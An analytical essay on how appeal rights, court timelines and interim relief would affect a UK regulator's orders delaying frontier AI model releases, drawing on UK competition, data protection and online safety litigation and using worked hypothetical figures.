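A developer that publishes the weights can't switch the model off, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and copying it. Suppose the risk of a £3 billion attack stays at 1% for every 12 weeks of use, and people use the downloaded copies for two years. The expected harm is then about £260 million instead of £30 million. Under Posner's formula, the developer would need about an 84% chance of winning to justify release, compared with about 38% for a service it could switch off.

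The real risk might fall over time, as companies repaired their systems and better models replaced the old one. It might also rise, because users can remove safeguards from a model they run themselves. In either case, a final judgment for the regulator would come too late to protect anyone from the copies already in use. The CAT said in Genzyme that it should prevent a final victory from being worthless, whether the regulator or the company wins.

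A short holding order, like Bellamy's of 16 April, would also be risky here. Three weeks without restrictions did little lasting damage to the market for home care, but a developer could publish its weights within hours. It would be safer to leave the enforcement order in force while the judge prepared for the first hearing, and to hear the developer within days. If the judge then allowed a limited release, the conditions should expressly forbid the developer from publishing the weights or giving them to customers.

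The same reasoning can favour the developer when a regulator orders a model's withdrawal. If thousands of people have already downloaded the weights, making the developer stop offering them may do little to protect the public. It would still harm the developer's customers, and a judge could reasonably give that harm more weight.

### Orders that expire before judgment

A short delay order creates the opposite problem. In Genzyme, the CAT mentioned a normal target of six months for deciding an appeal, and the 12-week order would expire in less than half that time. If the CAT had refused interim relief, the developer could win a judgment that the expired order had been unlawful without recovering any of its £48 million.

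The court might even decline to rule, because judges are often reluctant to decide disputes that no longer have any practical effect. In public law, they can make an exception when the same issue is likely to come up again. A developer with another model due in six months could argue for that exception, and a ruling might help it with the next order. A ruling would be less useful to a small company that had run out of money during the first order.

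In *NWL v Woods* (1979), a House of Lords case about a trade union's action against a ship, Lord Diplock said that when an interim ruling will in practice end the dispute, the judge should give more weight to each side's chance of winning. The Competition Appeal Tribunal has also said that it can look further into the merits when it needs to.

This would help a developer with a simple, strong point. If the regulator had misread nine unaided attacks as 21, a judge might quickly put the chance of success at 90%. The developer's expected loss from keeping the order would then be £43.2 million, compared with a weighted risk of £3 million from release, provided that nobody could download the model. But if the dispute was about whose forecast of criminals' behaviour was better, a judge could not form a reliable view in a short hearing, and the order would probably stay in force.

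The CAT told Flynn that it could apply again after a refusal if circumstances changed materially. The developer might likewise reapply if a rival released a model with the same abilities, or if independent testers found that new safeguards stopped the attacks. It would have to gather its evidence quickly, while the order still had long enough to run for a suspension to be worthwhile.

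## How long challenges take compared with model release cycles

A court has very little time to rule on a 12-week order. UK courts have occasionally decided a challenge to a regulator or minister within about three months, but a first judgment more often takes between eight months and two years. In that time a leading developer may replace its best model several times.

### Durations in real cases

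The Wikimedia challenge to the Online Safety Act rules was unusually quick. Digital Policy Alert's *Wikimedia Foundation filed lawsuit against Secretary of State* dates the claim to 20 May 2025. Judgment followed on 11 August, just under 12 weeks later. The foundation may have filed its claim slightly earlier, because Mr Justice Swift's order of 11 June mentions a request to amend the original claim and a witness statement dated 20 May.

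The High Court expedited the case, giving it priority over others. Johnson explained that the claim was in effect holding up part of a complex regulatory process, so the court considered permission and the main arguments together at one two-day hearing. A developer's case would not hold up the regulator, so the developer would need a different reason for expedition. The best would be that the order was about to expire.

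The CAT can also move fast, especially in merger cases. It heard Sainsbury's complaint of unfair procedure about one working day after receiving it, according to *Standard of review for the CMA's DMU*, a 2023 Linklaters article about appeals from the CMA's Digital Markets Unit. The article also cites other commentators' estimates of about six months for reviews of mergers and market investigations, and 11 months to two years for Competition Act appeals.

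TikTok's appeal against a data protection fine has been much slower. On 4 April 2023 the Information Commissioner fined the company £12.7 million over its handling of data about children under 13. TikTok appealed on 5 June, according to the First-tier Tribunal's *TikTok Inc & Anor v Information Commissioner* (2025). It argued, among other things, that it processed the data for artistic purposes and that the Commissioner therefore needed a court's permission before fining it.

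The tribunal dealt with that argument first and rejected it in June 2025. In *TikTok v Information Commissioner* (2026), the Upper Tribunal dismissed TikTok's appeal and sent the case back for a decision on the remaining issues. Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026) reported that ruling on 5 August 2026. By then the fine was 40 months old, and no tribunal had ruled on whether TikTok broke the law or whether £12.7 million was the right amount.

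| Challenge | Standard | Time to first judgment | Final outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikimedia | Judicial review, expedited | About 12 weeks from the claim | Claim dismissed in that judgment |
| FTDI | Judicial review, expedited | 8 months from the order | Order upheld in that judgment |
| Ofcom's demands for data | Judicial review | 8 months from the demands | Companies lost in that judgment |
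| LetterOne | Judicial review | 23 months from the order | Compensation still in dispute after four years |
| Four market investigations | Judicial review principles | 8 to 12 months from filing | 10 to 27 months from filing |
| Six Competition Act appeals that the CAT did not send back | Merits | 8 to 18 months from filing | The CAT's judgment, ignoring any further appeal |
| Phenytoin | Merits | 18 months from the first decision | Unsettled after almost ten years |
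| TikTok | Merits | 27 months from the fine, on one question only | Breach and amount undecided after 40 months |

The cases in the table are too few and too unusual to give an average for UK regulatory litigation. Commentators write about important or strange disputes. For example, Morrison, Carroll and Kloub (2026), in *Drug Rulings Clarify Pricing Test And Penalty Reviews*, call phenytoin and the hydrocortisone case two of the longest-running sagas in UK competition law. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgments* list gives the dates of more than 900 rulings but not how long the cases took, and many of those rulings concern private damages claims. The cases in the table do show that a court with a good reason to hurry can finish in 12 weeks, and that an appeal against a fine can last for years without reaching the main question.

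### What made the slow cases slow

The phenytoin dispute lasted 114 months from the CMA's first decision to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Pfizer Incorporated & Anor v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2026). The two rounds in the CAT took 46 months, and the two further appeals took another 40. The remaining 28 months ran from the first Court of Appeal ruling, on 10 March 2020 (Taylor Wessing, 2020), to the CMA's second decision. Judicial review can also lead to further appeals and a new decision by the regulator, so the merits standard does not account for all of the delay.

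Merits appeals probably take longer partly because they usually involve more evidence than judicial reviews. In the Wikimedia case, the claimants and the government relied on three witness statements, and nobody challenged the claimants' evidence. The tribunal in TikTok's case had 2,300 pages of documents and more than 1,600 pages of legal authorities for the preliminary question alone. It also heard cross-examination of a TikTok manager and considered a report by an Oxford professor of the philosophy of art on whether the videos were artistic.

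Judgments in long cases also take longer to write. Johnson gave judgment 19 days after the Wikimedia hearing, but the Court of Appeal took 20 weeks after its second phenytoin hearing, by which time a 12-week order would have expired.

Hearing a preliminary question separately can delay an appeal. In TikTok's case, 17 months passed between the direction to hear its artistic-purposes argument separately and the hearing, and some of the evidence turned out to be more relevant to the rest of the appeal. The split was meant to save time, because a win for TikTok on that argument would have overturned the fine without a full hearing. The Upper Tribunal called the effect on the timetable unfortunate and advised caution before dividing a case in this way.

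Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, has had a similar experience. The Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. More than three years later, the Upper Tribunal was still considering whether he had jurisdiction over the company (*The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). In December 2025 the tribunal gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

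These cases weaken the argument for an early hearing on a disputed AI test result. Such a hearing could still work if the tribunal fixed a date within weeks and the answer would settle most of the dispute. It would be fairly well suited to deciding whether the developer left a filter on during testing, but poorly suited to deciding whether the model is dangerous, because almost all the evidence in the case would bear on that question.

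When a court sends a decision back, the regulator normally sets its own timetable. In the cases Linklaters collected, the second decision took 183 days for groceries, 323 for payment protection insurance, 543 for private healthcare and 791 for phenytoin. The CAT can set a deadline, as it did in Floe Telecom's case against Ofcom, where it gave the regulator five months to reinvestigate and either announce that it planned to clear the conduct or set out its objections.

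### Whether judicial review is quicker

The government chose judicial review for digital markets partly because it expected quicker results. The law firm Linklaters disputed this. It had an interest in the answer, because it advises companies that bring such challenges and had argued for stricter scrutiny of the CMA. But it published the figure for each case, so others can check its reasoning.

It compared four judicial reviews of market investigations with seven merits appeals under the Competition Act:

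| | Judicial review | Merits appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 4 | 7 |
| Average time in court | 296 days | 354 days |
| Average time to a final decision | 541 days | 569 days, or 333 without phenytoin |
| Cases sent back to the regulator | 3 | 1 |

Judicial review was therefore about two months faster in court. Linklaters argued that this was the wrong measure because it leaves out the time the regulator needs to make a new decision if the company wins a judicial review.

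The article says in one place that court time starts with the regulator's decision and in another that it starts with the application to the CAT. The phenytoin figure of 477 days fits only the second. Two of the four judicial review figures also include applications to the Court of Appeal, while the phenytoin figure stops at the CAT's ruling. The real difference in court time may therefore be more than two months.

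A bigger problem is that the averages mix successful and unsuccessful challenges. If a company loses, the regulator does not have to decide again, whichever standard applied. The four judicial reviews may have taken longer overall because three of those companies won. A fair test would compare only successful challenges, but Linklaters did not separate them.

Linklaters also counted the phenytoin case as 1,984 days, ending with the CMA's second decision in 2022. The litigation has since continued past 3,500 days, which would raise the average for merits appeals to more than 780 days. Linklaters thought a court would probably have sent the case back on judicial review too, but if the companies had lost at that stage, the dispute could have ended years ago.

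One exceptional case can therefore reverse the result. Such a case hardly affects the median, which is still shorter for merits appeals, at 319 days to a final decision against 512 for judicial review. This is also weak evidence, because one of the two groups has only four cases. On these figures, judicial review appears to reach a first judgment a few months sooner, but it is unclear which route ends the whole dispute sooner.

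The first judgment matters more to a developer under a release-delay order, because the developer can release its model as soon as a court quashes the order. The regulator has more reason to worry about how long a second decision takes, because the model may be on sale in the meantime.

Linklaters also thought merger cases were a poor comparison, because the CAT moves faster when a deal is on hold. A developer temporarily banned from releasing a finished model would be in much the same position as the merging companies. The fast merger cases may therefore be a better guide to a release-delay order than the slower market investigations.

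### How quickly developers replace their models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single index of how capable models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch found 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top.

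A 12-week order could therefore outlast a model's time as the most capable one available. However, a model can still sell after losing the lead, because customers often stay with a slightly weaker model if it is cheaper or they have already built products on it.

The time between one company's releases may be a better measure of how much a delay matters. According to Epoch's release dates, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, followed by GPT-5.1 after 14 weeks, GPT-5.2 after another four, GPT-5.4 after another 12 and GPT-5.5 after another seven. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and its next three Opus models at intervals of ten, ten and six weeks. Both companies averaged about nine weeks between releases. Some of these releases were minor, though. GPT-5.1, for example, scored no higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

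Suppose a regulator had blocked GPT-5 on the day of its release, and OpenAI had filed a merits appeal the same day. If the appeal had taken 229 days, the shortest time in Linklaters' sample, the ruling would have come in late March 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. If the order covered only GPT-5, few customers would still have cared about the result. If it also covered later models with the same abilities, the ruling would have mattered a great deal, but OpenAI would have lost more than seven months of UK sales while it waited.

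### Two timelines for the 12-week order

The real cases allow a rough timetable for the invented developer, assuming it files its challenge two weeks after the order. An expedited judicial review would take 12 weeks from filing, as in the Wikimedia case. An expedited merits appeal would take eight weeks longer, the average difference Linklaters found, though that may be optimistic if engineers have to give evidence. A ruling on interim relief would take four weeks, about as long as the CAT took in Flynn. If the court sent the case back, the regulator would take 26 weeks to decide again, as in the groceries case.

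| Event | Judicial review | Merits appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order takes effect | Week 0 | Week 0 |
| Developer files its challenge | Week 2 | Week 2 |
| Ruling on interim relief | Week 6 | Week 6 |
| **Order expires** | **Week 12** | **Week 12** |
| Judgment with expedition | Week 14 | Week 22 |
| New decision, if the case goes back | Week 40 | Week 48 |
| Judgment without expedition | Week 44 | Week 53 |
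| New decision, if the case goes back | Week 70 | Week 79 |

Under both standards the order expires before judgment, and without interim relief the developer loses the full £48 million. Even if the developer filed on the first day and the court matched the Wikimedia timetable, the court would give judgment just as the order ended. The judicial review hearing would be in week 11, so a judge who announced the result immediately and gave reasons later could save the developer about a week's revenue, or £4 million.

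After the order expires, the regulator needs a new decision only if it still wants to restrict the model. If the court found a simple mistake, such as not letting the developer comment on one test, the regulator could make the new decision in much less than 26 weeks.

The choice of standard matters more when an order lasts longer. Suppose the order ran for 26 weeks. A successful judicial review in week 14 would save the developer 12 weeks of revenue, or £48 million, while a successful merits appeal in week 22 would save only £16 million. If the developer had a 20% chance of winning the judicial review and a 40% chance of winning the merits appeal, judicial review would still have the higher expected savings, at £9.6 million compared with £6.4 million.

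On the same assumptions, judicial review and a merits appeal are worth the same for a 30-week order. A merits appeal is worth more for longer orders, so a developer facing a year's ban should prefer it. The calculation assumes that the regulator does not immediately replace a quashed order, which favours judicial review. If the regulator did replace it immediately, a merits appeal would also be better for some orders shorter than 30 weeks.

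### Why a fine can wait

A developer that wins its appeal against a £20 million fine gets the full amount back whether the tribunal rules in six months or three years, and in many regimes it does not have to pay until the ruling. Even if it had to pay first and recovered no interest, a two-year wait would cost it about £2 million at an interest rate of 5%, which is as much as the delay order costs in half a week.

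In the phenytoin case, the CMA's directions took effect within months of its first decision. The Court of Appeal records that the price of a pack of the main capsules had fallen from £54 to £9.14 by April 2017. The argument over fines was still going on in November 2026.

Slow appeals against fines cause problems, mainly for regulators and the public. A fine does less to deter other companies if nobody knows for years whether it will stand. TikTok's fine concerns conduct between May 2018 and July 2020, and the service has changed since.

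Evidence also gets worse with time. The manager who gave evidence for TikTok had joined after the period in question, and the First-tier Tribunal found him of limited help because he had no personal experience of how the company worked then. An AI company's staff and models may change even faster. If the invented developer appealed its fine for withholding access, the tribunal might have to decide what a long-replaced model did in a test run by people who had since left. Both sides would need to keep the test logs and a working copy of that model until the case was over.

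## How appeal rights affect regulators and developers

Most regulatory decisions never reach a court. Rodger and Brook found that between May 2004 and April 2021, companies and complainants appealed only 26 of the 107 UK competition decisions open to appeal. Appeal rights can also affect decisions that nobody appeals, because the regulator considers what it might have to defend and the company considers what it might overturn.

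### Credibility and legal risk

A regulator's power to delay releases is *credible* if developers expect that the regulator would order a delay for a dangerous model, that the order would survive a challenge, and that developers would obey it.

The regulator's *legal risk* is that it might lose the case, have to pay legal costs, and be left with an unhelpful precedent. Such a precedent could badly hurt a new regulator. For example, if a court held that "likely to cause serious harm" meant more likely than not, the regulator would have to meet that test for every later order.

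A developer's legal risks are lost sales, disclosure and fines. A developer that challenges a decision may have to disclose internal test results that its rivals would like to see, and in a merits appeal its engineers would probably face cross-examination. A confidentiality ring would limit who saw the documents, but the judgment might still reveal something about them.

The credibility of the regulator's threat to make an order affects how much a developer spends on safety beforehand. Suppose the invented developer could avoid the 12-week delay by spending £20 million on better safeguards. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the regulator would otherwise make the order, its expected loss is £28.8 million, so the safeguards are worth buying. At a 30% chance, the expected loss falls to £14.4 million, which is less than the safeguards would cost.

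The developer's chance of winning in court hardly affects this calculation, because the order would probably expire before the court ruled. Unless the developer could get interim relief, the standard of review would matter mainly if it made the regulator more or less willing to act.

### The argument about incentives in Parliament

Peers argued about these incentives on 29 January 2024, during the committee stage of the digital markets Bill. Some wanted to reverse the government's decision to allow merits appeals against fines, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate.

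Baroness Harding, who had worked in telecoms, said that a technology company with a huge legal budget can afford to fight every decision, while a regulator cannot risk a full merits review of each one. The regulator therefore becomes cautious and doesn't bring the case. Companies also have less reason to cooperate if they expect to do better in court. She quoted a former general counsel of Apple, who said his job was to "steer the ship as close to that line as you can". She also asked why technology giants needed merits appeals against fines when small telecoms companies managed with judicial review.

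Lord Faulks thought wider appeals would in effect make the courts the regulator. Lord Vaizey doubted that anyone could keep an appeal about a fine from turning into an appeal about the whole case. Lord Clement-Jones feared that two standards would weaken deterrence and lengthen appeals.

The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that the merits appeal would cover only the penalty. If the CAT quashed a fine, the finding of a breach would still stand unless the company separately overturned it on judicial review principles. The peers did not get what they wanted. The minister's reply answers Vaizey's worry but strengthens the objection under Article 6.

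Vaizey accepted that merits appeals in telecoms had been worthwhile when Ofcom set prices using complicated calculations, because redoing the sums could be worth £50 million or more to a company. He thought judicial review was better for strategic decisions, such as making Sky offer its sports channels wholesale to competitors. An order delaying a model's release has elements of both. A tribunal could recheck how the regulator scored 30 simulated attacks, but deciding how much risk the public should accept is closer to the Sky decision.

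Harding's argument is plausible for a small regulator. Ofcom has added about 450 staff since it took on online safety, according to its chair in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), but even it faces companies with far more money. A frontier AI regulator would probably be smaller than Ofcom.

But judicial review has not stopped large companies from suing Ofcom. Meta alone has challenged Ofcom's fees, its demands for information and the categorisation of two services, all on judicial review principles. Some of this litigation may not be tactical. After losing the information case, Meta still maintained that Ofcom's demands went beyond what was "necessary or proportionate" (The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*).

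Tactical litigation is most attractive when filing a case suspends the decision, as it does with a digital markets fine. An order to delay a release would normally stay in force during a challenge, so a developer would gain no time by bringing a weak case. The rule on whether filing suspends a decision may therefore discourage weak challenges more than the standard of review does.

### What competition appeals show

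If merits appeals made regulators timid, the effect should be visible in competition law, where companies have had a full right of appeal since 2000. Lord Tyrie, then chairman of the CMA, complained to ministers in 2019 about "large teams of private sector lawyers" and years of dispute. He wanted the CMA to be able to act faster, with less oversight by the CAT. According to Rodger and Brook, his view was in the minority and widely opposed. The government considered weakening these appeals in 2013 and consulted on this again in 2021, but kept them both times.

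Two academics at the universities of Strathclyde and Leeds studied appeals against decisions by the Competition and Markets Authority, the Office of Fair Trading and sector regulators. The 26 decisions under appeal led to 37 judgments from the Competition Appeal Tribunal and six from the Court of Appeal. About 10% of appeals succeeded fully and 48% partly, counting each decision or judgment under appeal once.

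Many of the partial successes changed only the fine, which was the outcome in 30% of the CAT's judgments, or about 11. All but two of these judgments concerned a single cartel case, in which the OFT had fined 102 construction companies for rigging bids. One of the other two was an appeal by the golf club maker Ping, whose fine the tribunal cut from £1.45 million to £1.25 million. The CAT fully annulled the regulator's decision in only 8% of its judgments.

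When the CAT cut a fine, the average reduction was 72%, but more than half of these cases came from the construction judgments. Reductions that large would seriously weaken deterrence if they were typical.

The study gives some support to the claim that merits appeals discourage difficult cases. Over 19 years the competition authorities made only six findings that a company had abused a dominant position. They concentrated on blatant cartels, which are easier to prove. Rodger and Brook suggest that the CAT's tough early rulings may have reduced enforcement.

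Other explanations are that cartel members often confess in return for leniency, which gives a regulator ready-made cases, and that abuse is hard to prove whatever the appeal standard. The CMA has also brought more abuse cases in recent years, particularly against drug companies, even though the right of appeal did not change. Fear of appeals was therefore probably not the main obstacle to bringing abuse cases, though it may have been one.

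A study by Luis Mejia, which Rodger and Brook summarise, compared challenges to telecoms and competition regulators in the UK and Spain between 2000 and 2016. Spain's courts deferred more to regulators than the CAT did, yet issued more judgments on appeals. This suggests that narrow review does not guarantee fewer cases, but it does not prove that deference encourages litigation, because the two countries have different legal traditions.

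### Why success rates cannot settle the question

A 58% success rate for appeals could mean that UK regulators make many mistakes or that the Competition Appeal Tribunal interferes too much, because the figure does not show whether the regulator or the tribunal was right. It also counts the £200,000 reduction in Ping's fine as a success, alongside appeals that overturned a finding of abuse.

Some successful appellants wanted more enforcement. In several cases before 2012, complainants persuaded the CAT that the regulator had been wrong to reject their complaints. These cases are evidence that merits review can help complainants as well as the companies under investigation.

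The standard of review also changes which cases reach a tribunal. A regulator that expects close scrutiny may drop its weakest cases, and perhaps some strong ones. Companies also appeal only when they think it is worthwhile. The following invented figures show what this can do to a success rate, assuming that a tribunal overturns only orders that were wrong:

| | Judicial review | Merits appeal |
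| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders the regulator makes | 40 | 20 |
| Correct orders | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong orders | 10 | 2 |
| Appeals | 10 | 5 |
| Successful appeals | 2 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| Wrong orders left in force | 8 | 0 |

The success rate is twice as high under merits review, although the regulator makes far fewer mistakes. Merits review leaves no wrong order in force, but the public also loses the protection of 12 correct ones. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 12 models would do and how much the eight wrongly restricted developers would lose.

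A fair comparison would need similar decisions reviewed under both standards and an independent judgement of which were right. Competition law can't provide this. Rodger and Brook's sample contains only one decision that the CAT reviewed on judicial review principles.

The figures also don't show whether merits review makes companies more willing to accept a decision. Most decisions went unchallenged even though a full appeal was available, which is consistent with that effect. But some companies had confessed or settled, and others may have faced fines too small to justify the lawyers' fees.

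### Negotiating instead of appealing

A developer that objects to a proposed order can offer binding promises instead, known in competition law as *commitments*. The hypothetical developer might promise to release its model only to vetted customers for 12 weeks. This would halve its lost sales to about £24 million, and the regulator would not have to prove its case in court.

The appeal standard affects which safeguards a regulator can negotiate with a developer. A regulator that is confident of winning can hold out for strong safeguards, but one that fears a long merits appeal might accept weaker ones, such as a promise to monitor customers more closely. Nobody would record that concession as a defeat for the regulator, so it would not appear in appeal success rates.

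To encourage companies to settle, competition law allows their fines to be cut by up to 20% if they settle early and up to 10% if they settle later. A company that settles and then appeals can lose the discount, as happened to the musical instrument maker Roland in 2021. An AI regulator could safely offer the same discount on a fine, but it would be much harder to justify shortening a safety delay by two weeks because a developer had agreed not to appeal.

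Third parties can also challenge a settlement. In *Skyscanner* (2014), a travel comparison site objected to commitments that the OFT had accepted in a case about online hotel bookings. The CAT applied judicial review principles, saying that close scrutiny would remove the speed that makes commitments useful. It still quashed part of the decision because the OFT had not gathered the information it needed.

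A hospital that relied on the invented model, or a rival that faced stricter terms, might bring a similar challenge. The regulator would be safer if it published the proposed commitments and considered objections before accepting them.

### Keeping a model out of the UK

A developer can also avoid a UK regulator by not releasing its model in the UK. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best evidence on how often this happens. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 7% reached the UK later than the US or not at all. The figure for the EU was 11%.

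The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. They tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection rules on training models with personal data, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power. The 68 cases seem to count the EU and the UK separately, since 18% of 375 is about 68. The UK's share would be roughly 26, but the study's summary does not include how many of those were due to regulation.

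The study has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review, and companies do not always explain why they withhold or delay releases. Meta withheld or delayed about 15% of its releases in the UK, more than any of the other three companies. The UK never had to wait for the model ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index.

Smith uses the 7% figure to argue that regulation "is already delaying British access to frontier models". The study's more recent data do not support the claim that delays are continuing, because the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model from the UK in the first five months of 2026. The researchers thought that US national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access, after export controls led Anthropic to pull two models.

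John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider the risk that regulation delays access. That is fair, but the law has worked as intended if a company delays access until it has fixed a genuine data protection problem.

The study does not look at appeal rights, but it suggests that broad rights are not enough to keep models in the UK, because British data protection law already gives companies a merits appeal. Developers mostly seem to have stayed away because they were unsure what the rules meant, not because they had lost a case. According to the study, clearer guidance from regulators may partly explain why delays became rarer.

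A developer that withholds a model from the UK loses the same UK sales as it would under a delay order. Withholding makes commercial sense if meeting the regulator's demands would cost more than those sales are worth, or would reveal something that could harm the developer elsewhere. A developer can also threaten to withhold a model as a bargaining tool, and the threat is more effective if many British businesses depend on the developer.

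### Ignoring a fine from abroad

In August 2025 Ofcom threatened to fine the US internet forum 4chan for not answering a demand for information. Later that month 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They argued that Ofcom had not served its notices properly because it sent them by email, that the Online Safety Act violated their US constitutional rights, and that US law protected them from liability for users' posts (Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*).

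Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 that October. In March 2026 it added fines totalling £520,000, mostly for having no age checks on pornography, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026).

The American court dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because it had no jurisdiction. Judge Rudolph Contreras said the forums were using US courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield to protect themselves" (The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*). The forums could defend themselves in Britain or wait until Ofcom tried to collect the money in the US.

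The judge also said that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 4chan's lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) concludes that Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America. The judge's remarks are discouraging for Ofcom, but they were not needed to decide the case, and he did not rule that the fines were unconstitutional.

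Ofcom accepts that some fines will go unpaid. Its chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Act. One of the unpaid fines was under appeal and another was not yet overdue. But of the nine services with unpaid fines, four had blocked UK users, two had introduced age checks, and three remained available without the protections Ofcom wanted (LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*). All four pornography providers in one round of fines, totalling £875,000, have blocked UK users (Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*).

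A pornography site that blocks UK users escapes Ofcom's fine in practice, but a developer that blocked UK users from a new model would be complying with a release-delay order. This would partly reassure a frontier AI regulator, although determined users could still get round the block with a virtual private network, which hides their location.

Most leading developers would also find it hard to copy 4chan, which says it has no presence or operations outside the United States. A company with London offices and large British customers has assets that a UK court could reach and contracts it wants to keep. The exception is a foreign developer with no UK business that publishes its model weights for anyone to download. The standard of appeal would hardly matter to such a developer, because it would have no reason to appeal.

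Regulators can respond by seeking stronger powers at home. In *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom suggests letting courts restrict a service solely because it has not paid a fine. Ofcom also proposes orders against services that have blocked UK users but could easily return, and a lower threshold for interim orders. It says having to go to court limits how fast it can act, and asks the committee to consider giving it a new power to require urgent action itself. A developer with UK assets would have more to fear from this power than 4chan would, so Parliament would need to provide a quick way to challenge it.

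Foreign litigation also adds to a regulator's legal risk. Ofcom has refused a freedom of information request for the cost of the American case. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Byrne saying that two bills in the US Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would remove foreign regulators' immunity so that Americans could sue them in federal court. If either passed, a British AI regulator that won in the Upper Tribunal might still have to defend the same order in a US federal court.

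### Challenges to a decision not to act

Harding's account of incentives assumes that only the regulated company goes to court. If a regulator expects developers to challenge every delay but nobody to challenge a release, it has a reason to be too permissive. Campaigners or rival companies could counter this incentive if they had the right to challenge a decision to allow a release.

Competition law lets complainants appeal against a finding that there was no breach. In *Burgess* (2005), a firm of funeral directors complained that a competitor would not let it use a crematorium. The Office of Fair Trading found no abuse, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal found that there had been one and replaced the decision. Rodger and Brook report that the Tribunal said there was "in principle no difference" between an appeal against a finding of a breach and an appeal against a finding of no breach.

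A regulator cannot always prevent such an appeal by avoiding a formal decision. Under the CAT's case law, even an informal message telling a complainant that there seems to be no breach can count as a decision. If the same rule applied to frontier AI, a regulator's email telling a safety group that a model appeared safe enough might be open to appeal.

The standard of review would make a large difference. In a merits appeal modelled on the Competition Act, a safety group could call its own cyber specialists and ask the CAT to delay the model's release. If the CAT agreed, it would impose a restriction that the expert regulator had considered unnecessary. In a judicial review, the court would normally only order the regulator to reconsider its decision.

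Challenges on judicial review principles can succeed, as the *IBA Health* case on a health software merger showed. The group's chances would depend heavily on the statute's wording. If the regulator "may" delay a dangerous model, a court would be reluctant to interfere with a reasoned decision not to. If the regulator "must" delay any model above a risk threshold set by ministers, the court could check whether it had applied the threshold properly.

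Rivals are more likely than campaigners to have the money for a case, and they have more to gain from a weak one. Each week that a rival kept the hypothetical model off the market would cost its developer £4 million, and some of the developer's customers might switch to the rival. A tribunal could protect the developer by refusing to suspend a release unless the rival gave an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to cover the developer's losses if the challenge failed. A small safety group could not afford that promise, so the tribunal might need to exempt groups with strong evidence and no commercial interest.

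The timing would be difficult for either. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, a challenge that began after the release would come too late. Parliament could require the regulator to publish its decision and reasons a week before such a release, giving challengers a chance to seek interim relief. That week would cost the hypothetical developer £4 million even if nobody brought a case.
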